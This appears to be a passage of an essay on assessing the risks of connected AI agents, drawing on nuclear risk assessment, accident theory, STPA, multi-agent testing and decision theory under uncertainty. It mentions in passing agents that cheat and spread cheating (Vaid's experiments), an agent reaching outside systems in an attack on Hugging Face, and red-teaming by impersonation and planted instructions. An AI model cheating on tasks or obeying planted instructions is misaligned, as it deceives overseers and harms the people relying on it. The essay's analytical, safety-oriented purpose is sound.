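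This works because manufacturers have been refining the same basic design for about seventy years. They adopted electronic flight controls only after air forces had used them for decades, even though the lighter controls were expected to save a lot of fuel. Airlines have also flown near-identical aircraft for so many hours that very rare faults have had time to appear. Investigators trace each fault, and because the design hardly changes, what they learn still applies to the next aircraft.

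Concorde departed from the pattern. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved out of the pilots' way. It had no fatal accident for its first 24 years, but only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between them. (The Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period.) By the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash would have been compatible with a crash rate of one in 17,000. In 2000 a Concorde crashed on take-off from Paris. Downer calculates that this made it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. A single crash is weak evidence for that, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. It is better evidence that 24 years without a fatal accident had not shown Concorde to be safe.

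AI has plenty of service experience but no stable design. Popular models accumulate more hours of use in weeks than an aircraft type does in years, and a fault that takes a billion hours to appear may do so before the next release. Some behaviour carries over from one model to the next, which is why Williams and colleagues found it so hard to make predictions more accurate than the assumption that nothing would change. But between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the frequency of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

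Aviation regulators can at least ask whether a new aircraft is a light modification of an old one. Downer says in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that no rule can fully define the term and that much depends on the manufacturer's judgement. It is hard to say what would count as a light modification of an AI agent. In Vaid's experiments, adding a single sentence made cheating far more common.

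A further disadvantage of connected agents is that each system has only its own short service record. Downer contrasts jetliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied for anyone to check their predicted reliability against experience. One AI model may run in millions of identical copies, which makes it resemble a successful jetliner. But each company connects those copies to different tools, suppliers and other agents, so each resulting system is more like a reactor.

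## What risk assessment can say when failures cannot be listed

Nuclear engineers had seen too few meltdowns to measure how often reactors melt down, so they tried to calculate the rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. In their method, called probabilistic risk assessment, engineers work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, then combine the answers. A company with connected AI agents might want to borrow the method because it gives a risk figure for the whole system using data about its parts, though that figure covers only the accidents that someone has thought of.

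### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the smaller failures that would cause it. Suppose a retailer wants to know how often its refund agent will pay a large fraudulent claim. The claim has to fool the agent, and the spending limit that should block large payments has to be out of action, either because its program has crashed or because an employee has switched it off.

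Say the retailer receives 20 large fraudulent claims a year, and one in 50 fools the agent. The program is down 0.5% of the time, and employees leave the limit switched off 1% of the time. Either fault disables the limit, so engineers add the two figures and get about 1.5%. The payment requires both a fooled agent and a disabled limit, so they multiply 0.02 by 0.015 and get 0.0003 for each claim. With 20 claims a year, the retailer should expect 0.006 such payments a year, or one every 167 years.

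Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. A fraudster who waits until the limit is off makes the true rate higher than the product. Engineers can add this dependence to the tree once they think of it.

Now suppose the tree omits a route. A supplier's agent tells the refund agent that a manager has approved a payment, and the refund agent sends the money through an old payment service that has no limit. If this happens once in ten years, the true rate is 0.106 a year, almost 18 times the calculated one, even if every number in the tree is right. A fault tree with accurate numbers therefore gives a minimum for the risk but does not show how far above that minimum the true risk is.

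### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry had this problem from the start. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the US government's reactors at Hanford, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the company gave up partly because its staff had difficulty imagining every path to failure. In 1965 a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, did not believe the estimate and attributed the error to common-cause failures, which the contractor had no good way to estimate.

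In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to lead a much larger attempt. His team of more than 50 people combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what follows a first fault as each safeguard works or fails. They screened thousands of possible accidents. The NRC, which had taken over as regulator, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400.

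Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They also estimated a one in a million chance per year that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people, no higher than the chance of a meteor doing so. They conceded that there was "no way of proving" they had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

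#### What the critics found

The NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they said that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. Rasmussen's team had said the true figure could be up to five times higher or lower. Lewis and colleagues thought this margin was far too small, partly because data were scarce and the team had applied results from two reactors to 98 others.

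They could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. Any accidents the team had missed would make it too low, but the team had also made some cautious assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make it too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a contractor's reply to the review, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Even a defender of the study therefore thought it had greatly understated its uncertainty.

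The reviewers disagreed about the accidents missing from the analysis. Some thought these could raise the risk by a small factor at most, because there had been almost no sign of them in several hundred reactor-years of operation. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than one could conclude from operating experience alone.

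In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, and began with a small loss of coolant that the operators misread. Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident restored the method's reputation. Regulators had neglected the study's more useful finding, about which accidents mattered most, while critics and supporters argued about the total risk.

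#### How the estimate has held up

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in 2015 that Rasmussen's team had captured every important accident sequence and got the frequencies more or less right. His assessment is generous. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), the study gave no figures for the contribution of earthquakes or of fires and floods inside the plant. It also considered only reactors running at full power. In 1990 French researchers found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as likely while a reactor was shut down or running at low power as at full power. Analysts could find these gaps without discovering new physics, but they had to think of looking there.

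The accident record is a weak test of the total. US reactors of the relevant kind had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate is one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident in that time is 17%, so Three Mile Island alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

The worldwide accident record looks worse. One analysis that Siu and colleagues review counts three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) and estimates a rate of about one per 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000 everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years involved would be about 4%. But Rasmussen's team never claimed that the one in 20,000 rate applied to Soviet reactors, and Siu and colleagues object that worldwide averages treat all reactors as identical and ignore decades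 of improvements.

After Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments had not predicted the accident. Siu and colleagues answer that these assessments "do not make predictions". They compare an assessment to a model of two dice, in which seven is the most likely total but a twelve wouldn't prove the model wrong. This is a fair answer for a single accident. But Siu and colleagues accept that a list of reactor accidents may be incomplete, unlike a list of the 36 ways two dice can land. They also note that published error ranges usually reflect uncertainty about the numbers in the model and leave out accidents that nobody has identified.

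### Whether structure can replace the list

Perrow's theory seems to avoid the need to list failures, because it predicts accidents from a system's structure. According to the theory, if a system is complex and tightly coupled, some unlisted combination of failures will eventually cause an accident, even if such accidents are rare.

An accident that is certain to happen eventually may still be unlikely while the system is in use. A reactor with a yearly meltdown risk of one in 20,000 is certain to melt down if it runs for long enough, but the chance over 40 years is only 0.2%. Among 100 such reactors, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time is 18%. Whether a normal accident is a practical concern therefore depends on its rate and on how many systems people run, and normal accident theory doesn't supply the rate. Its critics also doubt that the accidents are inevitable in any useful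 sense.

#### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. They argued that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than theorists thought possible. This view became known as high reliability theory.

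Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described aircraft carrier flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity the group had studied. The crews were young and mostly inexperienced, half the officers left each year, and the ship had to rebuild its working routines about every 18 months. Yet the ship performed very well. Supporters of the theory credit habits such as learning from small mistakes and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem. They also dispute Perrow's claim that an organisation can't have both central and local authority, saying that authority can be central in some situations and pass to people on the spot in others.

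Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts, not rates, so part of the fall could reflect less flying. The Berkeley group also chose organisations because of their good records. To find out whether those organisations' habits prevent accidents, researchers would need to know how many organisations with the same habits had accidents anyway. Air traffic control may also be a poor counterexample, because controllers deliberately loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

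#### Near-misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near-misses in the records, although the arsenal had looked like a success for high reliability theory because the armed forces had strict discipline, many backups and no accidental nuclear detonation.

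One such coincidence happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes another coincidence in 1979, when someone loaded data from a training tape into missile-warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed. The US began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

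Sagan also argued that organisations learn less from such events than high reliability theorists suppose, because people have careers and budgets to protect. A defender of high reliability theory can reply that no weapon went off, so the safeguards worked. Since both sides can cite the same record as evidence, knowing how many barriers were left each time would help to judge between them. At Volk Field, one quick-witted officer kept the fighters on the ground, which fits Sagan's reading better, although another barrier remained because the pilots would still have needed a target.

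The alarm at Volk Field was a safety device, and such devices, like backups, can add new ways to fail. Boeing's 737 MAX is a more recent example. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software to compensate. The software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave faulty readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. AI companies face the same trade-off with monitors. If a monitor can freeze any agent's account, one false alarm could stop all the agents at once.

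#### Whether anyone can test the theory

Perrow's supporters can explain almost any safety record. They can say that they expected an accident at a complex plant, or that a plant that has run safely for 30 years just hasn't had its accident yet. If investigators find negligence, supporters can say it wasn't a normal accident. They can also say that a system that stayed safe for a century was perhaps more loosely coupled than it looked, and nobody can rule that out because there is no agreed scale for coupling.

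The theory makes one testable prediction, that more complex and tightly coupled systems will have more accidents than similar systems that are simpler and more loosely coupled. Wolf's study of refineries found this pattern, although the fires and toxic releases it counted can also have ordinary causes. The evidence therefore gives some support for using complexity and coupling to rank systems by risk, but not for forecasting when a particular system will fail.

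#### Faults that people knew about

Other critics think the theory makes accidents sound more mysterious than they are. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. *Machine Failing* points out that specialists knew about the fault and had already written a repair, but had not made it a priority because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the system running for so long. The battery was complex and tightly coupled, but the accident needed neither an unknown fault nor a strange combination of events, and a longer list of possible accidents would not have prevented it.

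*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people knew about the dangers before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Bhopal and other disasters, but that organisational, political and economic pressures stopped them from acting. Perrow accepts this for some of these accidents. However, such evidence shows how organisations drift towards failure, "not how often they end in failure", as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge of their own case studies.

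Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who works on software safety, disagrees with both theories. She argues that high reliability theorists confuse reliability with safety, since a part can work exactly as specified and still cause an accident, or fail without doing harm. She thinks Perrow gives up too early because he concentrates on backups and operators and overlooks designing dangers out of the system. She argues that engineers could have prevented many of the accidents he would call normal. Perrow could reply that engineers have to recognise a danger before they can design it out. Leveson's answer is to look for dangers at a level where there are few enough to list.

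### Starting from the losses

In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information the controllers receive. They go through each command a controller can give and ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they ask why a controller might give an unsafe command and decide how to prevent it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends STPA for AI risks that involve feedback and cascades, and more traditional methods for risks in which one event simply leads to the next.

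A hospital might, for example, use an AI agent to buy drugs from suppliers' agents. The loss to prevent is a patient going without a drug they need, and the hazard is the stock of an essential drug falling below three days' supply. The agent can place an order, cancel one or pause all orders. It gets information about the stock from a database and suppliers' messages, and a pharmacist can overrule it. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways.

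| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent doesn't order insulin although stock is low |
| Given when it does harm | The agent cancels an insulin order that the hospital needs |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent orders just after the last delivery before a holiday |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent pauses orders for a stock count and leaves them paused for a week |

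With three commands, the engineers have 12 cases to consider for each hazard. They then look for explanations. For example, the hospital's agent might cancel an insulin order that the hospital needs because a supplier's agent had reported an earlier order as "complete", meaning that it had left the warehouse. The hospital's agent would take this to mean that the insulin had arrived, add it to the stock figures and cancel the next order as unnecessary. Both agents would have worked as their designers intended, so a fault tree made up of breakdowns would leave this case out.

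The engineers can now add a rule that the agent may cancel an order only if barcode scans show enough of the drug on the hospital's own shelves. The rule blocks the cancellation whatever the reason for it, so it would work just as well against a forged message or a misread date, even if the engineers had thought of neither. This is the main advantage over a fault tree, because there are far fewer unsafe commands than ways of arriving at them.

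STPA still depends on lists. The engineers have to think of the losses, the commands and the connections between the parts. Listing these is manageable for an agent with three commands but much harder for one that can write and run its own programs. The diagram can also be wrong. Before the attack on Hugging Face, engineers at OpenAI could have listed "an agent reaches outside computers" as a hazard without foreseeing how it would happen. But they believed the agents were isolated from each other, so their diagram would probably have had no line between the agents. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how often its patients will go without insulin.

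### Testing groups of agents

Researchers have proposed running experiments on groups of AI agents to find failures that nobody has listed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, published by Australia's Gradient Institute, is among the most detailed guides. It covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent, and describes six kinds of failure, including cascades, common-cause failures and wrong assumptions about what another agent knows.

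The guide recommends testing in four stages, each exposing the organisation to more possible harm than the last. Engineers begin with simplified simulations, then test the agents in a realistic but isolated environment. Next, they run a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally they deploy the agents fully and monitor them. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous stage, the engineers should find out why before they continue.

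In a simulation, the agents are real but their surroundings are artificial. The hospital could run its purchasing agent for a simulated year, cut off a supplier halfway through, or add agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly. It could also use red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold information from one, or add a malfunctioning agent. The guide recommends red teaming over ordinary simulation for rare failures, since engineers could repeat a simulation many times without seeing one.

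According to the guide, these tests may show little. Simple games may reveal nothing about real work, and short tests can miss behaviour that develops over weeks. A more realistic simulation is harder to match to one workplace. Small changes in an agent's instructions or tools can make it, in effect, a different agent. The extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave. Engineers also can't assume that an agent's written reasoning explains what it did. If they use a language model to read the logs, they need to check its judgements against people's, and repeat the check whenever the system changes.

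To allow for these problems, the guide suggests a safety factor. If agents fail in 1% of simulated runs and engineers don't fully trust the simulation, they might multiply by five and plan for 5%. This doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, because five times zero is zero. Engineers could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is still plausible, which is 1% after 300 runs without a failure. They would still have to guess the factor. A factor of ten would have been too small for the GPT-5.4 behaviour that OpenAI's simulation underestimated 21-fold.

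Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical of current practice. They regard benchmarks and red teaming of AI models as component tests, which can be necessary but do not show that the surrounding system is safe. Barkett and colleagues suggest adding a pre-mortem, which takes little effort. Before a release, staff imagine that it has failed and write down the decisions that could have led to the failure. This can bring out worries that nobody had mentioned, but like a fault tree, it depends on what the staff can imagine.

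### Which results to rely on

Risk assessment is more dependable for comparing designs than for estimating total risk. Siu and colleagues explain that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission often looks at how much a proposed change would alter a plant's risk. The estimates with and without the change come from the same model, so many of its errors affect both equally and cancel out.

The refund agent's listed risks add up to 0.006 large fraudulent payments a year. Suppose that making an employee approve every large payment that goes through the limit would cut this to 0.001. If the unlisted risk is the same for both designs, the new design is better by 0.005 payments a year, however large that risk is. But the proportional improvement depends heavily on the unlisted risk. With no unlisted risk, the change removes about 83% of the total. If the old payment service adds 0.1 to both designs, the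 totals are 0.106 and 0.101, and the change removes only about 5%. The ranking can also be wrong if the new design adds connections, for example if the employee approves payments through another AI agent.

Engineers can also search for hazards without knowing how likely they are. Rasmussen's team drew attention to small leaks and to the loss of all electric power at a plant, and the NRC eventually made a rule about power loss in 1988. STPA and red teaming can similarly find hazards in AI agents. A search succeeds if it finds a hazard, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exist.

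A company can sometimes limit damage without knowing what will cause it. The retailer could keep $20,000 in the account that its agent draws on and require an employee to refill it. Whatever goes wrong, the agent can't lose more than $20,000 between refills, provided it has no access to other money or credit. This limits only financial losses, so the agent could still leak customers' addresses.

A total probability is much harder to defend. It can be reasonable for a part with a long record in stable conditions, such as the program that enforces the spending limit. For a group of agents whose models, instructions and partners keep changing, the unlisted failures could easily contribute more to the total than the listed ones, and nobody can say how much more. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to state the limits of its knowledge in such cases "without pressure to quantify" what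 it could not, except by giving bounds. The retailer could likewise report that the routes it has found would produce a large fraudulent payment about once every 167 years, and that it has no estimate for routes it has not found.

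## Whether unpredictability by itself favours caution

A retailer that has no estimate for the failures it hasn't found still has to decide whether to run its refund agent. Some people think the missing estimate is itself a reason not to. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can predict the harms of this system.
2. If nobody can predict the harms of an act, there is a reason to refrain from it.
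3. So there is a reason to refrain from deploying this system.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is partly true of coupled AI agents, since people can often foresee what kind of harm might occur, but not how, when or on what scale. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because it implies that unpredictability alone justifies caution, however small the possible harms and however large the possible benefits.

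V. Anantha Nageswaran, chief economic adviser to the Indian government, made an argument of this kind in a 2026 column for the Indian business newspaper Mint about the study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make AI agents misbehave. The researchers had recommended such testing for finding "unknown unknowns", and Nageswaran thinks that these failures change "the entire moral calculus of AI deployment". Rules about permissions, logging and liability cover only the failures people already know about, so he wants those who deploy agents to bear the burden of proof. He also wants long adversarial testing before agents are widely used in high-stakes settings.

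Nageswaran overstates premise 1. He writes that nobody predicted the failures and that the researchers had no list of weaknesses to test. But according to Shapira and colleagues, the testers tried impersonation, social engineering, exhausting the agents' resources and planting instructions in outside documents, all familiar methods of attack. Shapira and colleagues recommend this method of testing because one example is often enough to show that a weakness exists.

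His conclusion also depends on more than unpredictability. He would keep agents out of broad use if longer testing showed that their failures were too many and too unpredictable, and that the possible consequences were "too severe and irreversible". Someone could accept his conclusion and still reject premise 2, because an unpredictable system, such as a program that writes limericks, can do only minor harm.

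Taken literally, premise 2 gives people a reason to refrain from almost everything, including publishing a novel or having a child. It also gives them a reason against refraining. If a hospital turns down an AI purchasing agent, its tired staff keep copying stock levels from a spreadsheet, and nobody can predict all the harms of that either. Premise 2 therefore counts against both options and doesn't help the hospital choose between them.

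A defender might reply that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Many people hold this view, but it is an extra premise. It also helps little when the decision-maker already has a duty to prevent the harm, as a hospital does towards its patients.

### Mere possibility arguments

The argument that unpredictability alone justifies caution is what Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls a mere possibility argument. The negative form is that people shouldn't do something because it could have a bad effect, and the positive form is that they should because it could have a good one. Neither form includes an estimate of how likely the effect is.

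Some of these arguments are sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason at all to think it is. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

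The visitor gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger, so even a remote possibility of death is enough reason not to pull it. Like everyone, he also knows what a loaded pistol does. The warning works because he knows how serious the harm could be and how little he would gain, and neither of these follows from the harm being unpredictable.

Anyone can invent endless mere possibility arguments. Almost any act, or failure to act, could start a quarrel that grows into a war. Hansson would usually ignore such a possibility unless there is a reason to connect it with one option more than another. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that others happen to have raised, or picking those that suit an existing opinion. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* makes the related point that speculative scenarios can draw attention away from more urgent problems.

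Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, people look for an equally plausible opposite effect of the same act that matters at least as much. Brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, for example, but they might also let a disabled person move again. In the test of alternative causes, people check whether something equally bad could just as plausibly happen without the act. Some critics oppose nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could almost any other useful technology.

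Failing a test doesn't prove that the act is right. If the harm and the benefit are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out, and the decision has to depend on something else.

#### The tests applied to AI agents

Unplanned effects of links between AI agents are sometimes good. Connecting a hospital's purchasing agent to its suppliers' agents could cause a drug shortage in a way nobody has thought of, but it could also prevent one in an unforeseen way, perhaps by revealing that two brands of insulin depend on the same factory. Shapira and colleagues list a failed attack in which agents coordinated with each other over suspicious requests. In Vaid's experiments, the links that let cheating spread also carried honest agents' warnings against it. Opposing the hospital's connection only because it could cause an unforeseen shortage therefore fails the test of alternative effects.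 It also fails the test of alternative causes, because a clerk with a spreadsheet can cause an unforeseen shortage too.

The critic could argue more specifically that if 500 hospitals use agents that run on one model, a single misleading message could make all the agents cancel insulin orders on the same afternoon. Five hundred clerks are much less likely to make the same mistake at once, so this argument passes the test of alternative causes. To apply the other test, the hospitals would have to ask whether the shared model could also bring a benefit of similar size, such as spotting a contaminated batch everywhere at once.

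However, this critic no longer relies on unpredictability. The critic now names a mechanism, a kind of harm and a difference between the options, and the hospitals could test the claim by sending the same misleading message to several test agents. Hansson points out that people often strengthen a mere possibility argument in this way, by adding evidence. "Cigarettes can kill you" is a weak argument if eggs can kill you too, but it becomes strong once scientists have shown that about half of smokers die early from smoking.

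The tests leave a lot to judgement. Hansson considers insect-sized robots, which armies might use to attack, or to gather intelligence that could make war less likely. A critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a supporter can reply that better intelligence would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson does not settle the argument. People who disagree about AI agents can likewise keep raising new possibilities until somebody produces evidence about how often the effects occur.

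### Acts whose remote effects nobody knows

Moral philosophers face a more extreme version of this problem, because even trivial acts have effects that nobody can foresee. In 2000 James Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that many acts affect which people will exist, and those people's acts affect who exists after them. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total, so a consequentialist can hardly ever tell whether an act was right. This would apply even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. Since people can plainly tell that this decision was wrong, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

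Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both of them reach other places, which delays other people. One of those people may conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly change which child it is. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of the help.

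Such effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 remote effects, all the same size and each independently as likely to be good as bad. Their total will on average be about 80 times the size of a single effect, in one direction or the other. The total tends to grow with the square root of the number of effects. The remote effects of helping the old lady will therefore probably matter more than the help itself.

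Yet Greaves thinks people can ignore these effects when deciding what to do. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we assign both stories the same probability, they don't change the expected value of helping, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

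Greaves here relies on a version of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the rule, which can give contradictory probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided. If a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the rule needs limits but argues that nobody can do without it entirely. Doctors need some such assumption to work out from a test result how likely a patient is to have a disease.

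If Greaves is right, complete ignorance of an act's remote effects gives no reason for or against the act. Premise 2 is then false when unpredictability is greatest.

#### Reasons on both sides

Cases are harder when people do have evidence about the unforeseen effects but the evidence conflicts. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, partly by changing how many children families have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and sees no reason to give both sides equal probability just because the disagreement is unresolved.

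Coupled AI agents often have risks and benefits that are too different in kind to cancel out neatly. They act too fast for staff to step in, and copies of one model can all fail together. But they can also watch for problems around the clock and share what they find.

One response to complex cluelessness is to use imprecise probabilities, which give a range where the evidence doesn't support a single number. Greaves describes several rules for deciding with them. Suppose deploying a system has the higher expected value at one end of the range and not deploying it has the higher expected value at the other. Three of these rules then treat the two options alike, so they don't favour caution. A liberal rule permits both, because neither is worse across the whole range. A restrictive rule permits neither, because each is worse somewhere in the range. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether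 either is permissible.

Greaves also notices that many people give less to charity because they want more confidence that their money will do good. The uncertainty makes them uncomfortable, even though they don't believe that keeping the money would do more good. People who hesitate to deploy AI agents may feel a similar discomfort, which is not evidence that the old arrangements are safer.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and hard cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves allows. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more hopeful, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though nobody can trace all the effects of a single act. A hospital might therefore ask how similar changes to ordering systems have usually turned out. If it found out, it would know something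 about the likely direction of the unforeseen effects, and so have a reason to act or refrain.

### Aversion to imprecise odds

Premise 2 has looked weak so far, but there is a better argument for it in decision theory. Many people dislike not knowing the odds, and some theorists think people may reasonably let this dislike affect their choices.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the classic example. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins.

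| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Preferring A to B implies believing that red is more likely than black, while preferring D to C implies the opposite, since yellow wins in both C and D. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and do not want to change when told they are breaking the standard axioms.

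In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a rule called maxmin expected utility can describe such choices. For each option, the person works out the expected value under every probability in the range and takes the lowest. They then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In units of $100, the lowest values for bets A, B, C and D are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so A beats B and D beats C.

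Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If a fair coin decides which bet she gets, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler's main assumption is that she likes this hedge at least as much as either bet. They prove that anyone who satisfies this and a few more standard conditions chooses as if applying the maxmin rule to some set of probabilities.

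#### How imprecision can change a decision

Suppose a company will gain 10 if it deploys a system and nothing goes wrong, but lose 100 if the system causes a serious failure. If it doesn't deploy the system, it gains and loses nothing. With a 5% chance of failure, the expected value of deployment is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the company should go ahead.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of failure is somewhere between 0 and 10%. The middle of the range is still 5%, but at 10% the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so under the maxmin rule the company should not deploy the system. The decision has reversed only because the estimate is less precise. The company would even prefer a system with a known 9% chance of failure, which has an expected value of +0.1, to one with a chance between 0 and 10%.

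This is the best support for premise 2, but it depends on the size of the loss. If the possible loss were 50 instead of 100, deployment would be worth +4 even at the top of the range, so the company would go ahead.

Whether unpredictability favours caution also depends on which option has the imprecise odds. Suppose a hospital's existing ordering system gains 10 if it works and loses 100 if it fails. The only person who understands the system is about to retire, so the hospital can only put its chance of failure between 0 and 10%. After a long trial, the hospital knows that an AI agent would do the same job with a 9% chance of failure and the same gain and loss.

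| Situation | Option | Chance of failure | Value at middle of range | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Deploy system | 0–10% | +4.5 | **−1** |
| Company | Don't deploy | None | 0 | **0** |
| Hospital | Deploy AI agent | 9% | +0.1 | **+0.1** |
| Hospital | Keep existing system | 0–10% | +4.5 | **−1** |

Under the rule of choosing the option with the better worst case, the company should hold back but the hospital should deploy the agent, even though the middle estimate favours keeping the existing system. The rule therefore doesn't always favour leaving things as they are.

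The company's calculation also uses more knowledge than the bare argument provides, because someone has had to list the outcomes, value each one and set a 10% limit on the chance of failure. In great uncertainty, where some outcomes are unknown, people may have no lowest value to compare. If they imagine an unlimited disaster, they can imagine one for either option. If a company limits the range of outcomes for deployment but assumes its existing arrangements are perfectly safe, its caution comes from that assumption rather than from unpredictability.

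#### Whether the aversion is rational

The maxmin rule is an unusually pessimistic way to treat imprecise probabilities, and other rules give different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes several. One uses the highest expected value instead of the lowest, which favours deploying the company's system. Another takes a weighted average of the two. With values of −1 and +10, it favours deployment if the best case gets more than one-eleventh of the weight (about 9.1%). Ellsberg suggested a weighted average of the worst case and the best available estimate. If that estimate is 5%, the company should deploy the system as long as the estimate gets more than about 18% of the weight.

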